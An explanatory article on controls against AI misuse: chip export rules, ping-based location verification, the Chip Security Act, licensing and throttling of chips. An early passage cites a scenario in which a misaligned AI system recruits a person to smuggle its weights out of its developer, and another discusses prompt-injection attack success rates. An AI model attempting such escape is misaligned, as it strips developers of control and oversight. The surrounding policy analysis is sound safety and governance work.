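# Controls against misuse of AI models: chip restrictions, model provenance and human oversight

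## What is misuse of an AI model, and where can it be stopped?

Misuse of an AI model means a person or group deliberately using it to cause harm. Criminals use models to write scam messages and malicious code, and abusers use them to make sexual images of people without their consent. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers can try to prevent misuse from outside the model by building restrictions and checks into chips and data centres, tracing where a model came from, and having people decide who may use a model and for what. Refusal training, content filters and watermarks on generated content also limit misuse, but they work inside the model or on its output.

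There are many documented cases of misuse. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of independent experts, found that systematic data on how common and severe most AI harms are remains limited.

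### Misuse, accidents and misalignment

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Because misuse must be intentional, the definition covers a person who asks a pharmacy's chatbot how to poison a relative, but not a pharmacy whose chatbot gives out a wrong dose by accident. They acknowledge that "harmful" is a value-laden word, and keep to cases that large parts of society would call harmful.

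*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes misuse from other risks by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Mistakes have no adversary, and structural risks arise between many parties, none of them solely at fault. The paper's definition of misuse also requires that the harm go against the developer's wishes. This excludes DeepNude, an application that removed the clothing from photographs of people, as its makers intended. The broader definition, which lacks this requirement, covers DeepNude and is better suited to controls on chips and models, since a hostile developer needs both.

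Some studies use the word even more loosely. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, borrows its terms from the European Union's AI Act and defines misuse as any use that departs from the provider's intended purpose. A clinic that relied in good faith on a general chatbot for diagnoses could count as misusing it, so totals based on this definition can include uses that were not malicious.

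People can misuse a model even when it works as intended, since one that follows instructions perfectly will help a fraudster as well as an accountant. Making it more obedient doesn't prevent this, so something else has to limit who can instruct it and for what purposes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats what a person can do with AI as a function of the person's ability, the system's ability and conditions such as the available tools and restrictions on use. Misuse can also combine with misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle it out of the developer's computers.

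### From computing power to harm

Suppose a fraudster wants to send convincing, individually written letters to thousands of pensioners. Getting from the idea to the money takes five steps, and different people can try to stop the fraud at each one.

The fraudster first needs computing power. Large models run on AI chips, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. The fraudster can buy these chips, rent them from a cloud provider or use a home computer instead. Export rules limit which countries may buy the best chips, and cloud providers can use know-your-customer checks to identify who is renting them. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its enclosure that report or limit the chip's use, could provide another check. Many of these mechanisms depend on remote attestation, in which a device sends a cryptographic proof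 of its identity and of the software it is running. A hospital might require this proof from a rented server before sending it patient records.

Restricting access to chips does little to prevent misuse that needs little computing power. Anderljung and Hazell describe how, in 2021, two researchers used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules to see what would happen. Using a 2015 MacBook, they produced a list of more than 40,000 in a few hours.

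The next place to stop misuse is the model itself. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored as a file. DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the file, run it and change it. Anthropic's Claude 4 is a closed model, which people can use only by sending requests to a service. The operator of a service can ask for identification, reserve risky abilities for vetted users and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has control only before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues note that this stops many casual users, but not a motivated person who finds another copy.

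Attackers can also steal a closed model's weights or access to the model. As of December 2025, no theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed. Stealing access is much easier. Anthropic describes a political hacker who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to reach a closed model.

The version of a model that its developer released may refuse to write the letters, so the fraudster may want to change it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A law firm might fine-tune an open model to draft contracts, for example. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A start-up might put 100,000 mathematics questions to a strong model and train a small one on the replies. People misuse both methods when they fine-tune open models to remove their refusals,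 or distil closed models to get similar abilities outside the developer's control. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The control at this step is provenance, the record or evidence of what a model came from and how somebody changed it. Two cryptographic tools support it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, so a bank that downloads a model can compare its copy with the fingerprint on the publisher's site. A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A phone uses this method to reject a software update that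 its maker did not sign. Neither tool directly stops a fraudster, who can use an unsigned model, but both help honest users avoid altered copies and give investigators hashes and signatures to compare.

Nobody is watching if the fraudster then writes the letters with a model on a private machine. If the model runs on a closed service, the provider can log requests, flag odd accounts and refer them to a human reviewer. A single scam letter may look just like a marketing email, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, but an account that repeatedly produces such text is easier to spot.

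Finally, the letters have to reach people, and the money has to reach an account the fraudster can empty. Banks, telephone companies and the police run the controls at this stage. For a would-be poisoner, the equivalent control is a chemical supplier's screening of orders.

Anderljung and Hazell call the sequence from capability through harm to response the "Misuse Chain", and they think later controls are usually better targeted because more is known by then. Nobody can tell from a question about a network's weak points whether the person asking wants to attack the network or defend it. They still favour early controls where later ones are weak, where the harm is very large, or where the early control barely affects honest users. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) splits the early controls into those that change which abilities developers build and those that change who gets them.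 Identity checks and vetted access are in the second group.

### Three kinds of misuser

How much a control matters depends on who is trying to get past it. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorted hackers by skill and resources in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It put highly capable states at the top, novices at the bottom, and less capable states, the companies that sell to them, and organised crime in between. A similar division works for misuse in general, and the table roughly shows what each kind of misuser can do without help.

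| Step | Controls at this step | Lone novice | Organised criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting computing power | Export rules, chip mechanisms, cloud providers' checks | Home computer or a small rental | Rents, or steals access | Buys at scale unless export rules prevent it |
| Getting a model | Release decisions, identity checks, vetted access, security of weights | Downloads an open model or opens an account | The same, plus stolen accounts | May also train its own |
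| Changing it | Provenance records and tracing | Usually relies on a version somebody else modified | Can hire or train people to fine-tune | Can fine-tune and distil at scale |
| Using it | Logs, account monitoring, human review | Yes, for simpler tasks | Yes, against many victims | Yes, for long campaigns |
| Acting in the world | Bank checks, screening of orders, police | Often lacks money channels, materials or a laboratory | Has money channels; weapon materials are harder | Has its own agencies and laboratories |

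Export rules on chips are aimed at states and do not affect a novice who never buys a data-centre chip. An identity check may deter a novice, but an intelligence service can supply a false identity. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which even a large criminal group would struggle to afford, so nearly everyone except states depends on a model that somebody else made.

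Sources disagree about how far apart the three still are. In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced cyber operations. Most others would reuse commercial or open models, and novices would improve from a low level of skill. Sixteen months later Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. In one of its cases, the hacker who used stolen keys, a French speaker who seems to have worked alone, broke into European political and media organisations and took about 140,000 records, including some on people's political opinions. In another, criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. In a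 third, a Russian espionage group ran largely automated campaigns against more than twenty organisations.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it says they are not typical. The lone hacker had also built a custom scanning tool, which takes more than a beginner's skill. So there is good evidence that one skilled person can now do what used to take a team, but much weaker evidence that an unskilled person can. People also still picked the targets and went through the stolen data. But the quality of an attack is no longer a good guide to who is behind it, so it seems safer to tell misusers apart by what they lack: chips, money, a laboratory, or a government that protects them from arrest.

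### How the International AI Safety Report sorts safeguards

Bengio and colleagues list seventeen technical safeguards in their 2026 report and sort them by where they act. Six make the model itself safer, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data. Seven, including hardware-based monitoring and the "human in the loop", monitor or control a model in use. Four, including model identification and heritage inference, help outsiders track models and their output after release.

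They say that hardware-based monitoring offers a unique way to see what computations are running on a chip and who is running them. However, they also say that it cannot catch every kind of threat and that some versions need specialised chips.

Model identification means giving a model, or one particular copy, a recognisable mark, either a distinctive behaviour or a pattern in the weights. Heritage inference means working out whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another. Both help with forensic work and with understanding how models spread. However, some modifications defeat the marks, and making them more robust is an open problem. Using heritage inference to map open-weight models thoroughly would take large projects that nobody has yet completed.

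Human oversight is essential in some safety-critical uses, according to the report, but people decide slowly and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The report mostly discusses people who check an AI agent's decisions in fields such as finance or healthcare. Its list of safeguards doesn't include reviewers who decide whether a customer should have access at all. Their job is different, so the evidence on human oversight applies to them only in part. The list also gives no figures for how well each safeguard works, and the report identifies the lack of evidence from real-world use as a key difficulty for policymakers.

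### Measuring whether a control works

We can compare a chip lock with an identity check on four measures: the share of misuse attempts each stops, the extra time or money the misuser must spend, the misuser's chance of being caught, and the burden on legitimate users.

The share of attempts a safeguard stops means little unless we also know how many attempts each attacker makes. In prompt injection, an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed roughly 7% of the time, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.5. A safeguard that stopped 93% of attempts would then stop only about half of the attackers who tried ten times. This is one reason developers combine several controls, an approach called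 defence in depth.

A misuser can also switch to another model. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Being shut out of a closed model may therefore delay a determined person by some months, or by an afternoon for a job as simple as a scam letter. This is why added time and money should be counted separately. Estimating risk from such delays is harder. Shah and colleagues note that attack tests can show how difficult a dangerous ability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

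The chance of being caught depends on records that link an act to a person. If a provider can trace a text back to an account when the police bring a warrant, some people will hesitate to misuse the model. This deterrent fails when someone uses a stolen access key, because the records lead to the key's rightful owner.

To account for a control's effect on legitimate users, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. The first compares the total harm of misuse with the total value of honest use. The second compares how strongly the control affects misusers and honest users, including how often it catches a misuser and how often it wrongly flags an honest person. Suppose a service has 10,000 customers, ten of them misusers, and a check turns away nine of the ten along with 1% of the honest customers, about 100 people. If one misuse does fifty times as much harm as one honest use does good, the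 check prevents 450 units of harm and 100 units of benefit, a ratio of 4.5. If the harm is only five times as great, the ratio falls to 0.45, and the check does more harm than good.

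## Can a chip prove where it is, and would that stop smuggling?

Export controls are the main limit on who can buy the computing power that large models need. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules, but they govern sales, and chips can be moved long distances after they are sold. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Location verification, which means checking where a chip is, would help fill that gap, and Congress may soon require it.

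### How restricted chips reach China

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so US officials have few chances to stop a shipment. The designers also rarely sell straight to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and each sale is an opportunity for smugglers, as Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained in an October 2026 interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

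Smugglers usually work through a third country. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described a typical route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced likely routes using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, and found chips reaching Chinese universities and passing through Southeast Asian ports. Russia gets chips in similar ways. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

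Nobody knows how many advanced chips are smuggled into China. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for location checks, cites an estimate of 140,000 in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. Tavenner cites one of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, enough to build one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Together, these figures imply that smuggling more than doubled in 2025, but they may come from different models, so the trend is much less certain than the rough size. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum, and researchers then have to estimate how much smuggling nobody detected. The true total is twice the known amount if half of the smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is.

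In March 2026, a grand jury indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a large American server manufacturer, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the case gave new urgency to a bill that would require chip companies to do more to prevent smuggling. A House committee approved the bill the following week.

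Nvidia has changed its position too. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes him pointing out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged smuggling. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he still maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules. The remaining dispute is about how much smuggling there is and who should have to look for it.

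### How a ping limits a chip's distance

The most promising way to check a chip's location from afar is to time a message to it and back. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains the method, which has five steps:

1. A regulator or a trusted company sets up a landmark server at a known place.
2. The server sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a timer.
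3. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. This reply is a simple form of remote attestation.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip and not from another machine.
5. The server works out the greatest distance that the signal could have covered in the time.

Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal travels out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 km. Light in an optical fibre is about a third slower, so the limit there is about 100 km. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the signal's speed, the maximum distance is *v* × *t* ÷ 2.

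Suppose a company says that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city gets a reply from one of them after 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 1,500 km away, or 1,000 km if the signal travelled by fibre. Shenzhen, where the New York Times found vendors openly selling restricted chips, is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. A reply from there would take at least 16.7 milliseconds even at the speed of light, so the chip isn't in Shenzhen.

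If the reply takes 40 milliseconds instead, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km. That range includes both Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur, so the test barely narrows down the location. A reply can be late for many innocent reasons. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path, and IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. IAPS also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A ping can therefore exclude places but can't pinpoint the chip. A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from a chip at either a short or a long distance.

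Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance of each. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at between 10 and 1,000 km. That is poor compared with a phone's satellite positioning, but export officials mostly need to know whether a chip is outside China, and a circle of several hundred kilometres is often small enough for that.

The regulator also has to choose which signal speed to assume. A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum is safe, because no signal can travel faster. A limit based on the speed of light in fibre gives a smaller circle, but a signal that goes partly by radio or satellite could beat it. With the safer limit, chips that are where they should be fail the test more often. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought they might fail in more than half of cases. Careful calibration and servers close to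 the chips would help.

Nearby servers are most needed next to restricted countries. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a server in Seoul can rule out Qingdao only if the chip replies within 4 milliseconds. For a chip in Busan, at the other end of South Korea, the round trip through fibre alone would take more than 3 milliseconds. A small detour could use up the remaining time, so Busan would probably need its own server. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdansk would need a reply within two-thirds of a millisecond to rule Kaliningrad out.

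Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get reliably through the walls and metal of a data centre. IAPS recalls that researchers from the University of Texas at Austin once sent false signals to an $80 million yacht and steered it off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. A chip that reports its own satellite position depends on whatever signal it receives, whereas with a ping the regulator's own server does the measuring.

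### Which method works best?

In September 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough comparison of the options so far. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They covered physical inspections, video inspections, inspections in which the owner mails the chip to an examiner, inventory software, and methods that work out a chip's location from signals. The signal methods included pings, satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

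Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or not accurate enough. To compare the two, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. They also scale better, because a server can check thousands of chips remotely, while an inspector has to visit each site.

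The result holds across 10 million scenarios, so it doesn't depend on a single assumption about prices or smuggling rates. But it only compares two methods inside a model, and it can't show how real smugglers would respond. CSET expects that BIS would get leads to investigate and that smugglers would have to spend money getting round the checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is unknowable.

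The researchers also warn that location verification has significant shortcomings, which they think have received too little attention. Some come from the way pings work. A chip smuggled from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen will probably stop replying rather than report its new location, but a chip that has broken down or is sitting in a warehouse will also stop replying. A missing reply is therefore only a reason to investigate, and somebody has to find out who had the chip last.

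Another weakness is that a ping proves only that the chip's secret key is near the server. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose instead identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

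How much these weaknesses matter depends on who has the chips. IAPS expects even imperfect checks to deter companies that are very afraid of being caught. The checks would probably also deter companies that would cheat if they could do so secretly, since they would have to keep their story consistent at every check. A state that doesn't mind being caught could get past the checks, but it would have to spend more and might lose its suppliers when it made a mistake. IAPS compares the checks to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled senders get through.

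CSET recommends that if Congress wants location checks, BIS should at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. CSET also recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip is meant to be, even if the chip changes hands. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Otherwise each owner would report on its own chips, including any owner that had just sold them to a smuggler. An independent operator, certified by BIS, should run the landmark servers, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest in checking its own customers. Inspectors would visit the sites that the pings flagged.

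### What would it cost?

The published cost estimates seem to contradict each other. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer, which also cites IAPS, says the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

Transformer treats the $1 million as the price of updating the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them. The servers would then be a separate expense, which would remove the contradiction, but the IAPS summary clearly includes maintenance in the figure. At $25,000 per server per year, $1 million would pay for about 13 servers for three years, with nothing left for the software. IAPS thinks several landmark servers each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia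 and Western Europe, which are far from China and Russia. Thirteen servers would barely cover those regions. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, where the risk of smuggling is greatest, would need about one server for each large city or small region.

So the lower figure makes sense only for a small network or one that uses existing servers. Using existing servers is realistic, because developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips with servers rented from Google. A dedicated worldwide network would cost several million dollars a year, which fits CSET's judgement that the cost is feasible but "non-trivial". Even $12.5 million is only about 0.2% of the estimated value of the chips smuggled in 2024. The server figure excludes the cost of investigators to follow up leads, and BIS is already short of staff and money for enforcement.

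### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The act covers the high-performance AI chips that already need an export licence for China. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* identifies these chips by their export codes, 3A090 and 4A090. The Center for AI Safety supports the act, as does the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

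The bill would require every covered chip that leaves the United States, or changes hands abroad, to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has diverted it. The mechanism could use pings, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) explains that it could also be a site inspection or a statement by the company. The law's effect will depend heavily on which option the Commerce Department chooses, because a company's own statement is far weaker evidence than a timed reply to a ping.

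The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared its deadlines with those of the original:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year |
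| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two years of the assessment |

If the March deadlines survive and the Act becomes law this December, the first mechanisms will be due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not follow until the end of 2030, though Commerce could act sooner. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that officials could put in place in about a year, so the first deadline looks reachable. The March version would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. CSET considers this record essential, because officials can't tell from a ping that a chip is in the wrong place unless they know where it should be.

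The Act is not yet law. House and Senate negotiators have put it into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, whose text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the bill also contains two other measures on chip exports, and Congress is on track to pass it within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers. The president would then have to sign it.

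### The case against tracking chips

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more optimistic in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

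There is firmer evidence that the basic technology works. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documents, its processors already contain the necessary key. Nvidia also sells something close to a location check. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could show which country a chip is in, but wouldn't say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Fleet Intelligence is opt-in, and a smuggler would not install it, but its existence makes it hard to argue that collecting such data is impossible. It is fairer to criticise location checks as untested, since a demonstration on a few cooperative machines is very different from checking hundreds of thousands of chips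 whose owners may be trying to cheat.

Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases, and better timing won't change this. A location check can show BIS that a chip has left the country it was sold to, but not who is using it.

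Other critics worry that the checks would create new security holes. They often mention a backdoor (a hidden way into a device) or a kill switch (a way to disable the chip remotely). In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia replied that its chips had neither and that both were bad ideas. Transformer notes that pings need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the Chip Security Act doesn't require them. The March version requires a mechanism to verify whether a chip has been diverted, which is possible without being able to switch it off. The Center for AI Safety adds that the software couldn't detect what models a chip was training or what data it was processing. Chip operators already collect more detailed information, such as power consumption and temperature.

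These replies are convincing about the ping, but less so about what might be added later. IAPS suggests that regulators could eventually combine location checks with "region locking", which would slow or disable a chip that failed to prove where it was. The March version of the Act lets Commerce require stronger mechanisms after its assessment. A foreign buyer could accept that today's software only reports a location and still worry about the next update. Any program that answers outside messages can also contain ordinary bugs, so it would need independent testing before anyone installed it on most of the world's AI chips.

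The worry about trust is partly commercial. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that tracking could backfire if it was meant to preserve American leadership in AI. Customers who dislike American surveillance might buy from Huawei instead. The Center for AI Safety replies that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while it puts Chinese demand for just one Nvidia model, the H20, at 1.8 million. On those figures Huawei would have few chips to export, although its output could grow. IAPS also argues that reliable checks could increase trade, because the United States could sell to countries it would otherwise have to restrict as a whole. Nobody has good evidence of how many customers would leave. The answer may depend on whether buyers trust whoever runs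 the servers, which is another reason to give the job to an independent operator.

Some supporters think the Act is too weak. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that its inspections are "periodic", so owners who know the date could move anything incriminating before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by making some visits at short notice. The word "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its rules. CSET's plan would also help, since inspectors would go wherever a ping had failed instead of following a calendar. But if Commerce accepted scheduled inspections alone, they would be unlikely to catch a careful smuggler.

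### What location checks do for misuse

Location checks matter most for organisations that need many chips, such as a state laboratory that wants to train a leading model. A few suitcases of smuggled chips wouldn't be enough, so it has to keep buying thousands through the same kinds of intermediaries. Each purchase gives BIS another chance to notice that chips have stopped responding to the checks. If the checks made smuggling slower and more expensive, such an organisation would have less computing power or would get it later.

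The checks would do little about chips that have already been smuggled. The Act applies only to chips that are exported or change hands after the rules take effect, so the hundreds of thousands smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would keep working unchecked. To stop a smuggled chip from running, its designer would need something stronger than a ping, such as offline licensing, which makes a chip depend on regular permissions. An organisation can also rent chips in a country where they are legal, and those chips would pass every location check. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Senator Tim Scott mentioned reports at the December hearing of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

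Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. When Washington relaxes the rules for a chip, buyers have less reason to smuggle it, but they also get the computing power the rules were meant to deny them.

A shortage of chips could indirectly affect smaller misusers by delaying the next models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which release some of the strongest open-weight models. Honest users would have to wait too, and there is no good estimate of how long the delay would be.

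Otherwise, the checks don't reach individuals, who can run a small model on a home computer without a chip that the export rules cover. This gap may be growing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smaller models are becoming more valuable as people adopt them for specific tasks, even when their developers didn't use the most advanced chips.

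## Can a chip limit what is run on it?

A smuggled chip that fails a location check still works. To disable it, or to prevent a legally bought chip from doing forbidden work, designers would have to build a limit into the chip or the machine around it. They could make the chip require licences, restrict how many chips an owner can link together, make the chip produce proof of what it has run, count its operations, or use a second processor to control it.

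Companies already sell some of the necessary parts for other purposes. But nobody has shown that a complete system would withstand an owner who wanted to defeat it, and there is no direct evidence yet that any of these limits reduces misuse.

### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip does a set amount of work and then needs a new signed permission. The chip can check the permission without a network connection, so the scheme also works in data centres that are cut off from the internet. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that existing chips might be able to run after a firmware update:

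1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, along with any details the regulator asks for, such as its location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file signed with its secret key. The file names the chip, has its own serial number and states how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run.
3. The chip checks the signature, the identity number and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has used before.
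4. The chip permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with every cycle. At zero, the chip stops computing until the owner loads another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so it would use up the licence in just under a week. A chip loses the rest of its current licence when its power goes off, so a thief who unplugged one could run it only on any unused licences that came with it. Shorter licences would stop a stolen chip sooner, but the chip's secure memory may have room to record only tens or hundreds of them. If it had room for 100 and the chip was meant to last five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days.

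*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme in which a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, rather than stop completely. The paper compares this with Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain features of their Intel processors. Intel's product shows that licence checks can work commercially, but its customers, unlike smugglers, usually want to stay on good terms with Intel.

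*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) tested more precise ways to slow a chip, using a simulator of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, running typical language-model calculations. Reducing the chip's L2 cache, a store of recently used data, to an eighth of its size cut performance by up to 80% while the model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect while it was writing an answer. Slowing access to the cache had the opposite pattern, affecting writing much more than reading. The extra circuitry would be tiny. A regulator could therefore slow a chip without shutting it down, but an 80% cut only turns a one-hour job into a five-hour one. That could give investigators time to act, but it wouldn't stop a misuser who was willing to wait.

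### Limits on linking chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so another approach is to restrict the connections between them. The best-known version is the "fixed set":

1. The manufacturer or regulator assigns a certain number of chips to a group, called a pod.
2. When the machines start, the chips use cryptographic keys to identify one another.
3. Chips in the same pod exchange data at full speed.
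4. Connections to any chip outside the pod are much slower. One proposal would limit them to less than one gigabyte per second, whereas an H100's fastest links can carry about 900.

A university with a 64-chip pod could do its research without permission, but a company that bought 200 such pods couldn't easily combine them to train a leading model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes an adjustable version, in which the chips encrypt their traffic and a regulator supplies keys for only as many connections as it has approved. This would make it easier to replace broken chips, a common job in large clusters.

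However, developers are learning to train models with much less communication between chips. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can produce models that match the best ones, which are much larger. If they can, limits on linking chips will lose most of their value. O'Gara and colleagues expect licensing to be less affected, because each chip would still need its own licence wherever it was.

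### Proving what a chip has run

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or change. Even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to look inside. It can prove what it is running by remote attestation:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has the manufacturer's signature.
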